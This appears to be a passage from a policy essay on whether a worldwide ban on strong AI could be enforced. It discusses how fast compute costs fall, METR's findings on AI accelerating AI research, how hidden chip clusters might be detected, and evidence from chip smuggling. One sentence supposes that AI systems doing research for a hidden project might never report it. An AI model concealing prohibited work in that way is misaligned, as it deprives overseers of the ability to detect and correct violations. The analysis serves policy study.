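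The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached a given level of capability with the least training compute at the time. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. These figures measure catch-up progress, the rate at which later developers can match what somebody has already achieved, and they include the later stages of training.

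A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave good reasons to think that its estimate is too high. Newer developers may tune their models to the tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also do more of their reasoning when they answer a question, so some of the computation has moved from training to use. A hidden group would still have to run this computation on the same few chips. The critic still thought 16 to 26 times a year was reasonable, or perhaps slightly high, as a measure of how fast the cost of a given benchmark score falls.

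The older estimate has problems too. *Selection bias in observational estimates* describes the bias that arises when the quality of developers' methods is correlated with the size of their budgets. If the richest developers also have the best methods, a statistical analysis attributes some of the effect of those methods to spending and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if developers with small budgets have the best methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite a correction by Whitfill that might reduce the measured progress about tenfold. Dividing 22,000 by ten still leaves a doubling every year, and at that rate the group in the example would wait seven and a half years.

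Even the cautious estimates give the objection's first premise some support. Once an ability has been demonstrated, it gets cheaper quickly enough to matter within ten years, as long as the research continues.

### Whether the decline would continue under a ban

All these rates come from an industry that spends enormous sums on research and mostly works in the open. A ban would end both the spending and the openness, at least for the most capable models, and there is evidence that progress depends on both.

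To find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much extra computation each model needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of network, but the actual advantage of combining them was 7.9-fold. Even after adding estimates for improvements they had not tested, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

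They concluded that much of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. The main example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all leading language models now use. In the experiments, its advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as the target became more demanding. They estimated the advantage at about 77 times for the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, and even larger for those of 2023. The transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data together accounted for 88 percent of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

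A gain of less than a hundredfold over eleven years works out to at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the group with 16 chips would need nearly 13 years to get its 200-fold reduction. Supporters of a ban could fairly say that the familiar estimates describe the gains of large companies and overstate those of small groups.

But a cluster of 16 H100s could train much larger models than these experiments used. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated their figures for large runs. In a year, 16 H100s could perform more operations than OpenAI used in 2020 to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A hidden group would therefore already get much of the transformer's benefit. It would miss only future improvements that help at a still larger scale, and nobody knows how many there will be.

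The experiments also don't directly show how much computation people need to discover a new method, as opposed to benefiting from it. A commenter in the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that researchers would not have made most of the advances if computing had stayed expensive. They find methods by trial and error, and leave the failed trials out of their papers. When each trial costs more, they try fewer ideas and make small adjustments of no lasting value. On this view, a limit on chips also slows the research that would make the limit obsolete. The same discussion includes a concession that hardware limits will eventually not be enough.

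*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) gives some idea of how large this effect could be. It uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. The labour may come from people or from AI. Research compute is what researchers use to test ideas, and it excludes the final run that produces a finished model.

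In January 2025, DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation that includes the H100, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. A hidden group with 16 chips would have about 3,100 times less compute. Even if it had just as many equally good researchers, its progress would be about 37 times slower according to the formula. At that rate, a company that had made its methods three times more efficient every year would improve them by only about 3 percent a year. No one has tested the formula over such a range, so the exact number means little, but the result suggests that 1.2 times a year is not an absurdly optimistic assumption for one isolated group.

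Stopping research worldwide is harder than stopping one group. Universities would continue to work on statistics, computer chips and smaller models, and some of their findings would help people developing AI in secret. Scher and colleagues expect to enforce their restrictions on research through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. The assumed rate of 1.2 times a year is about a sixth of the earlier pace of three times a year on a logarithmic scale. To slow progress that much, a ban would have to suppress most of the relevant research in every major country.

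A ban would probably slow catch-up progress more than research at the frontier. A company that follows a leader knows that the goal is achievable and often roughly how the leader got there. It can also train its own model on the leader's answers instead of producing good data itself. If leading companies obeyed a ban, followers could go on copying their existing releases, but would soon run out of new things to copy. It would therefore be a mistake to apply MIRI's figure of 16 to 60 times a year to abilities that nobody has reached.

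A sudden discovery could still shorten the wait. Suppose progress under a ban had slowed to 1.2 times a year and somebody then found a method as good as the transformer. With a 7.9-fold gain, the 29-year wait in the example would fall to about 18 years. With a 77-fold gain, it would fall to about five. Someone with no wish to break the ban could make the discovery, such as a mathematician who publishes it while working on an unrelated problem. Google's researchers developed the transformer while trying to improve machine translation. Enforcers can plan for a steady decline in cost by lowering their limits every year, but they can't plan for a sudden drop, and they might not hear about the new method until other people had used it.

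### AI systems that do AI research

AI now does part of the research, which is the most serious reason to expect progress to continue under a ban. METR examined this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and published the results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff saw internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

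METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi quotes METR's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the company had made about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

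If the doubling applied in full to algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the hidden group's wait would fall from 4.8 years to 2.4. METR did not claim this. It measured how quickly the best models improve, which isn't the same as how quickly an old ability gets cheaper.

The finding is also less certain than the headlines suggested. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's reservations. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR estimated AI's share of the acceleration at about 80 percent and called that number highly uncertain. Outsiders can't easily check any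 of this, because Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, some of the methods that make research fast at the leading companies have not yet spread to others. A ban that came soon could keep them from spreading, provided that nobody stole them and former employees kept them secret.

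The systems still work mainly as assistants. METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mostly by helping people and much less by working alone, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, its model Claude does at least large chunks of the work in more than 90 percent of the company's research, under close human direction, but does not operate fully autonomously in any part the company measured. A hidden group would therefore still need good researchers, at least for now. METR saw no clear obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

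Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. He argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. When he counts that growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He concludes that regulators should limit the compute companies use for research. METR's statement about training compute is consistent with his argument, since a company can run many more experiments without growing its final training runs any faster.

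This disagreement matters a great deal for a ban. If AI labour alone drove the acceleration, a group with a copy of a good model could carry on the research in a basement. If the labour needs a large amount of compute to test its ideas, the group would have to split 16 chips between running the model and running experiments, so each additional copy of the model would leave less hardware for testing. In Greenblatt's formula, a group with a thousandth of a company's research compute would need about 285 times the company's labour to keep up.

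The limit on chips therefore seems to survive METR's findings for now, but it would be weaker against AI systems that needed far fewer experiments. Human researchers differ widely in how well they choose what to test, and an AI system might become much better at it than any of them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Casar responded the next day by posting "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, Reason reports. Banning that process makes sense if the aim is to stop costs from falling rapidly, since it would prevent the development most likely to make every other limit obsolete.

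### Old abilities and new ones

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, which is what people usually mean when they say that AI is getting cheap. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same money. Developers with the most compute gain from both, so Pilz and his co-authors expect them to reach new and possibly dangerous abilities first, with smaller developers reaching the same abilities later.

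The delay before others catch up with the leading models is short. Amodei judged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Epoch researchers found in August 2025 that a single expensive gaming card could run models as good as the leading ones of six to twelve months earlier, and estimated in October that the best models with published weights trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. These figures are about a year old and compare only released models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, points out that companies keep more powerful models for internal use, so the true delay is longer.

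The figure for gaming cards applies only to running a finished model, which someone else trained on a far larger machine. A person who can run last year's best model at home has a useful tool that might help with hacking or weapons, and preventing this would require monitoring personal computers. But that person is still far from being able to train a new leading model.

If the large companies obeyed a ban, the performance effect would end for them, but the access effect would continue for everybody else. Small groups would gradually catch up with the best models that existed when the ban began. They would then be at the frontier with a small fraction of the compute the companies had used, and with nobody to copy. The rapid fall in the cost of old abilities doesn't directly show how long they would need to go further.

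The first premise is therefore well supported for abilities that companies have already reached, but much less so for strong AI if that is still some way off. In the same January 2025 essay, Amodei estimated that developing systems more capable than most people would take millions of chips, and he expected it to happen in 2026 or 2027. The computing required would have to fall 62,500-fold before a hidden group with 16 chips could do what a company could do with a million of the same chips. That would take about 60 years if the requirement fell by a factor of 1.2 each year, and about ten years if it fell by a factor of three.

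But strong AI would become an old ability once a company had built it, and the rates for catch-up progress would then apply. The same 62,500-fold reduction would take about four years at a rate of 16 times a year and less than three at 60 times. If the company had published the weights, or thieves had copied them, nobody would have to wait. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it in place today, but warn that later advances could make it less effective. It may already be late if OpenAI's president was right that GPT-6 Astra could qualify as AGI.

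## Secret development and the chance of detecting it

Critics who expect secret projects to succeed under a ban seldom distinguish between the states and groups that might run them. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a reply to the Future of Life Institute's statement, warns that research outlawed in the West would move to China, that North Korea or Iran could pursue superintelligence covertly, and that criminals or terrorists might build black-market versions from leaked code. A Western ban would not bind China, so China would have nothing to hide. If it had joined a worldwide ban, it would have to deceive inspectors and foreign spies. A criminal gang would only have to avoid the police, but it might never be able to afford the chips.

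### Who could hide a project

In 2025, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000. At that price, 100 chips cost about $3 million, 10,000 about $310 million, and a million about $31 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. If Amodei was even roughly right that strong AI would take millions of chips, only a rich state or a very large company could build it in secret today.

Scher and colleagues name two main threats to their agreement: secret projects backed by member states, and countries that never join. A large member state is the best equipped to cheat, because it has money, trained researchers and chips from before the ban, and can use secrecy laws to keep its staff quiet. Its strongest motive may be the suspicion that other members are cheating too. Signing a treaty doesn't prove good faith. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention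 against such weapons. But a member state is also the most exposed to detection, because it has inspectors in its data centres and rival intelligence services watching it closely. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet. They want an agreement soon, partly because they fear that governments will build such facilities after recognising the strategic value of superintelligence.

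A country outside the agreement is not subject to inspections and may develop strong AI openly. Scher and colleagues concede that methods for detecting hidden violations do nothing to prevent open ones. Against a non-member, they would use export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions, and finally any other means the agreement's members have of disrupting the work. The non-member's main difficulty would be getting chips, because nearly all the manufacturers would be inside the agreement. A company could move to such a country, but it would need its government's protection, so in practice enforcers would be dealing with a state.

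A small private group has few staff and shows few outward signs of its work. The threat of retaliation deters governments but might do little to deter a cult or a terrorist cell. Such a group lacks computing power, but falling costs could change that. If better methods cut the computation needed for some dangerous ability a hundredfold, a project that now takes 10,000 chips would take 100, which a successful drug gang could afford. Until then, a small group has a better chance of stealing or downloading a finished model than of training one.

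### What enforcers can observe

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers at the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, examined how well enforcement would hold up as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. They divided enforcement into tracking new chips, monitoring chips in known facilities, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

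New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies make them. The industry depends on TSMC and ASML, and on three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow every chip from the factory to a monitored building, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. A secret factory would become more feasible as the required chips became simpler, but they expect it would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

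*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts to describe six "largely independent" layers of verification for chips in known facilities. Security features inside the chips could log the chips' activity. Separate devices could intercept data passing between chips, and others could measure physical signs of activity, such as power use. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

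The methods that rely on people are ready now, but nobody knows how well they would work. Many of the devices for the technical methods don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around these methods until engineers make substantial progress on them. Their plan covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it isn't meant to catch a small group.

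The MIRI draft would start with inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips. They would check that medium-sized training runs use only methods from an approved list. A new and unexplained method would be evidence of forbidden research, perhaps done elsewhere. Inspectors could also compare a facility's reported work with its electricity use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests converting measured energy into a rough count of operations, though detecting smaller violations would require more precise measurements.

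None of this helps with chips that inspectors can't find. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in China with no named owner, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too. That would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

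Investigators can also look for data centres. Epoch's staff already find them using public sources. According to 404 Media, they estimated the capacity of one Meta site from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and aerial pictures of cooling equipment. The data centres Epoch has found hold only 15 percent of the world's AI chips, but it was looking only for the largest ones.

How easily a site can be found depends mostly on its size. A facility with 10,000 H100s uses about ten megawatts and produces so much heat that its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which Joshua Clymer's software searched satellite images and identified every data centre in his sample above ten megawatts, but missed every smaller one. The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement of how easily each size of cluster can be found, and how long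 the cluster would take to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations if each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Operations in a year | If nobody tries to hide the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 × 10²⁴ | no distinctive outward sign |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 × 10²⁵ | hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 × 10²⁶ | mostly detectable |
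| 100,000 | 3 hours | 3 × 10²⁷ | detectable |

A site too small for satellites to pick out could therefore complete a prohibited training run in less than two weeks. That would be a serious breach of the agreement but probably not a disaster, since companies trained existing open models with four or five times as much computation. Deliberate concealment is more worrying. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 chips, but they can't fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. A facility at the top of that range could do 3,000 times the legal limit of computation in a year.

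Electricity records have similar weaknesses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above ten megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also use that much power, but inspectors could probably visit those too. A cluster of 100 chips, however, uses only about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. If a test wrongly flagged 1 percent of one million premises, inspectors would have to visit 10,000 that had no cluster.

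Tracking researchers may be a better way to detect a secret project than looking for its buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so a government could notice if several dozen of them disappeared from public work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that restrictions on research are working, including some aimed at secret projects, and ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

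Large projects are also more likely to leak. Suppose each employee independently has a 0.5 percent chance of informing on the project in a given year. A project with 200 employees then has a 63 percent annual chance of a leak, while one with 20 has less than a 10 percent chance. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because a government can frighten a whole workforce at once. If a hidden project could use AI systems for most of the research, leaks would be less likely, because the project would need fewer people and the AI systems might never report it.

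Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, expected severe political resistance to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. If a military keeps inspectors out for ordinary security reasons, its rivals cannot tell whether it is also breaking the ban.

### The odds of finding a project in time

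Koopmanschap and Barten give no probability that enforcers would find a hidden project, partly because it depends on what intelligence agencies can do, which the agencies don't publish. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). This is a target rather than a measured success rate, and it applies to material that inspectors already keep accounts of. The paper assumes the same rate for undeclared enrichment, where inspectors have no accounts to check.

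Several weak checks can together make detection likely if they are independent. Suppose enforcers rely on sales records, satellite and power monitoring, whistleblowers, and foreign intelligence, and each has a 30 percent chance of exposing a given project in a year. The chance that the project escapes all four is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so the enforcers have a 76 percent chance of finding it within a year. Over two years, their chance rises to 94 percent.

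But the checks may all fail for the same reason. Aerial surveys need access to a country's airspace and power monitoring needs help from its electricity companies, so a hostile government can obstruct both. It can also falsify sales records and threaten whistleblowers. Suppose, for example, that half of all secret projects are careless and each check has a 55 percent chance of exposing one in a year, while the other half are well protected and each check has only a 5 percent chance. Averaged over all projects, each check still has a 30 percent chance of exposing a project in a year.

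| Chance of discovery within | Four independent checks, 30% each | Half careless, half well protected | A well-protected project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 76% | 57% | 19% |
| 2 years | 94% | 67% | 34% |
| 5 years | over 99% | 82% | 64% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why an agency could have an impressive record and still miss the project that matters most, since most of its early successes would be against careless offenders. The longer a project takes, the more likely the agency is to find it, and even the well-protected project will more likely than not be found if it needs five years. Falling costs make enforcement harder because a project that needs fewer chips is less likely to be found in any given year and can also finish in fewer years.

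The history of nuclear treaties is somewhat encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no clear, prominent case of a state violating a nuclear test ban, though the evidence about the 1979 Vela incident, a possible test, is mixed. The international monitoring system also detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, and a training run produces no comparable signal. Hidden weapons programmes are a closer parallel. Of the ten states widely considered to have acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa did not promptly announce them, and the public count would omit any state that kept its programme completely secret.

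Some researchers are more optimistic about detecting secret AI development because the hardware is so concentrated. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2040* in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let each other verify the slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the scenario's claims that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the projects working in the open.

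That may be true, but it is less reassuring under a ban. The plan allows open projects to continue, so they could stay ahead of a hidden one. A ban would stop them, and a hidden project could then overtake them just by continuing. The remaining 1 percent would also be a lot of hardware, about 200,000 of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, although scattered among many owners.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

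American export controls are the closest thing so far to a test of restrictions on AI hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still taken chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's.

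Epoch combined two estimates to reach its figure. For the first, it compiled cases of diverted or missing chips from indictments and news reports, equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s, then adjusted for allegations that might be false and for undetected smuggling. For the second, it estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many chips each one sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

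The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch could not measure this share directly, so it assumed a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, guided by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is fairly close. Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

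A few very large cases account for most of the known total. In the biggest, American prosecutors accused several employees of Supermicro, which builds servers, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they specifically allege that servers worth $510 million arrived there. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia counted at its sites. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that Megaspeed's complex ownership may have ties to China. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court, and missing chips have not necessarily reached China.

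The deception in smaller cases can be quite ordinary. A Texas businessman bought thousands of Nvidia chips through a shell company in Houston, The Wire China reports. The seller, Lenovo, said the buyer had falsified his identity and paperwork, and the court documents don't suggest that Lenovo took part. Fortune (2026) describes another case, in which prosecutors put messages between the accused in the court record. One of them allegedly told another to delete every mention of China from a message to possible partners, and assured him that nobody could use their conversation as evidence.

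Epoch points out that detecting chip smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. Its 25 percent figure is therefore the share of smuggled chips that is eventually detected, often after the chips have arrived. Late detection is enough to punish a smuggler, but enforcing a ban on strong AI requires finding the chips while they can still be seized.

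Supporters of a ban can fairly answer that export controls are much weaker than the system they propose. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise openly. If China had joined the ban, its police would be looking for the same chips as American customs officers, and the law would require manufacturers to track each one. The smuggled chips are also spread among many buyers, and nobody has shown that a secret project has gathered even 100,000 of them in one place.

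Still, the smuggling shows that a profitable trade can move hundreds of thousands of chips past the authorities of the country that designs them. Enforcing a ban would require finding those chips or persuading China to declare them. Scher and colleagues expect that voluntary declarations won't be enough, because China and the United States will each assume that the other is hiding chips.

### Evidence from restrictions on use

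Restrictions on using AI have been even easier to evade. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Google searches and data from Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed a significant rise in the use of tools to get around the block.

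In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy (2024) studied scientists' use of ChatGPT, including in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer it, such as China and Russia. They trained a classifier to recognise the words ChatGPT tends to use, by comparing scientific abstracts before and after ChatGPT had polished them, and applied it to papers on three preprint servers. They estimated that by August 2023 scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6 percent of the papers, and that use was 7.7 percent higher in countries without legal access. The difference appeared before a major legal alternative was widely available in China. The classifier detects a style of writing, so it could be wrong about individual papers. Scientists who write in a second language may also have more use for ChatGPT, which could explain the higher use in restricted countries.

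Both studies are good evidence that people will get around a local restriction on a useful service, but poor evidence about secret development. The programmers and scientists needed only an internet connection, because OpenAI was still running the model on its own chips in a country where it was legal. Under a worldwide ban on developing strong AI, there would be no such country and no finished system to connect to. The studies would be much more relevant if a company built strong AI before governments tried to stop people from using it.

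### Whether states would comply and enforce

Many supporters of a ban don't expect verification alone to prevent secret development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, think states would obey a ban out of fear for their own survival. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a section of the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that critics who expect a country to cheat imagine leaders who see a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They think no one is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so a secret project would be suicide. In their view, a government that understood this would want to sign the treaty and help enforce it.

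They expect that if a leader still disagreed, a coalition of the United States, China, Russia and other powers could deter him by making clear that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives. They accept that this could require military force, and point to the American strike on Iran in June 2025, which was meant to disrupt Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons. They also think that eighty years of restraint might be enough, which is about as long as humanity has had nuclear weapons without fighting a large nuclear war.

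The argument is strongest against cheating by a state whose leaders believe superintelligence would kill them whoever built it, even their own scientists, because they would have nothing to gain from building it in secret. Leaders who thought control was difficult but possible might fear a rival's secret project more than their own, so they could support a ban in public and still cheat. Scher and colleagues, who also fear superintelligence, acknowledged that as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was concerned enough to agree to a halt.

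Fear of strong AI would also do little to deter people who don't expect it to kill them. A company founder who trusts his own safety methods, or a small group that thinks its project is harmless, could break the ban in good conscience. Governments frightened enough to enforce the ban could police such people more easily than each other.

Enforcement is hardest against the states best able to cheat. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions and international law. The strike on Iran hit a country without nuclear weapons, and nobody could safely do the same to China or the United States. If inspectors found a secret project in either country, the other would have to rely on threats, sabotage or its own project. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address this problem, because their analysis ends when somebody detects a violation.

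Even a false suspicion could break the agreement. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a hidden project will succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. That choice would be less desperate if they had more time. If governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the ban might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues' proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they accept that a violator could then move much faster.

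## Strong AI that nobody set out to build

Inspectors and whistleblowers can expose people who knowingly break a ban, but they are much less useful when the people responsible believe they are obeying it. The objection's third premise is that strong AI might emerge from permitted work without anyone intending it. People who say this can mean several different things, each of which a ban would affect differently: that a computer network wakes up by itself, that a model trained for one purpose turns out to have some other ability, that users make an existing model much stronger without retraining it, or that many limited systems together amount to strong AI.

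### A network that wakes up

In 1993 Vinge suggested that large computer networks "and their associated users" might wake up as a superhumanly intelligent entity. He included the users because he thought it would be easier to build on human intelligence, where the hardest problems are already solved, than to work out what intelligence is and build it from scratch. His example was USENET, an early system of online discussion groups. He believed the computer systems of the time would have broken down under their own complexity if the people running them had not had help from USENET's "group mind". He expected this use of the internet to advance faster than other ways of combining people with computers, and perhaps to bring about the singularity first.

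If the users count as part of the network, the claim is hard to dispute but has little to do with a ban. Large groups of people with good computers, such as universities, already solve problems that no single person could, and nobody proposes to ban such groups.

Without the users, the network would need some mechanism that made it intelligent. Connecting computers lets them exchange data but doesn't make them intelligent. A language model becomes capable because a training procedure measures its errors and adjusts billions of numbers to reduce them. Natural selection did something roughly comparable for animal brains. No known process rewards the internet as a whole for reasoning better. Some of its software adapts to congestion, but this only improves data delivery. Vinge proposed no mechanism, and the internet has grown enormously since he wrote without any sign of becoming intelligent.

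A ban would make no difference to this possibility, because there would be nobody to prosecute and no training run to measure, and governments would not switch off the internet as a precaution. Regulated development would not prevent it either, so the possibility is no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

### Abilities that surprise the developer

Vinge's other accident, in which researchers adjust a few parameters and get far more than they expected, is more plausible. Training regularly produces abilities that nobody specifically planned.

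In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes on many tasks and called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar sums until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. OpenAI had trained these models to predict text, not to do arithmetic. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such jumps by extrapolating from smaller models.

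Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has n symbols and the scorer gives credit only if all of them are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p and its errors are independent, it will get the whole answer right with probability pⁿ. The table shows the result for ten symbols.

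| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on each symbol rises steadily from 50 to 95 percent therefore seems to make no progress for a long time and then to improve suddenly. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for the arithmetic, the improvement was much smoother. They also found that more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

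Their reply is convincing about the tests, but it doesn't remove the danger of surprise. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Testers could foresee the ability by measuring progress on each step, but only if they already knew which ability to look for. Later work on forecasting is not very encouraging. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined existing data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes in the experimental setup could alter the trend completely.

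Still, an unexpected skill is far from accidental strong AI. The abilities in dispute were narrow, such as arithmetic and unscrambling words. Neither side described a model that jumped from mediocre to human level at most tasks at once. The companies with the largest training runs are trying to build very capable general systems, so if one of them got strong AI sooner than it expected, it would be unintended only in its timing.

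Limits on training compute work better against this kind of accident than against any of the others. A developer has to carry out the training and can be held responsible, and inspectors can stop a run that exceeds the limit without having to predict what it would produce. Smaller models would still develop unexpected abilities. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic appeared at only twice the compute at which the MIRI draft begins monitoring, and at a fiftieth of the compute it forbids. But people will probably have already seen a small model's unexpected ability in larger models from before the ban, which makes it easier to recognise even with fewer people testing. The protection would weaken if better methods let developers train a model stronger than any existing one without exceeding the limit.

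### Stronger models without new training

Developers can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. They can let it compute for longer or give it tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Or they can write software around it, usually called scaffolding, that divides a task into steps, keeps notes and checks the results.

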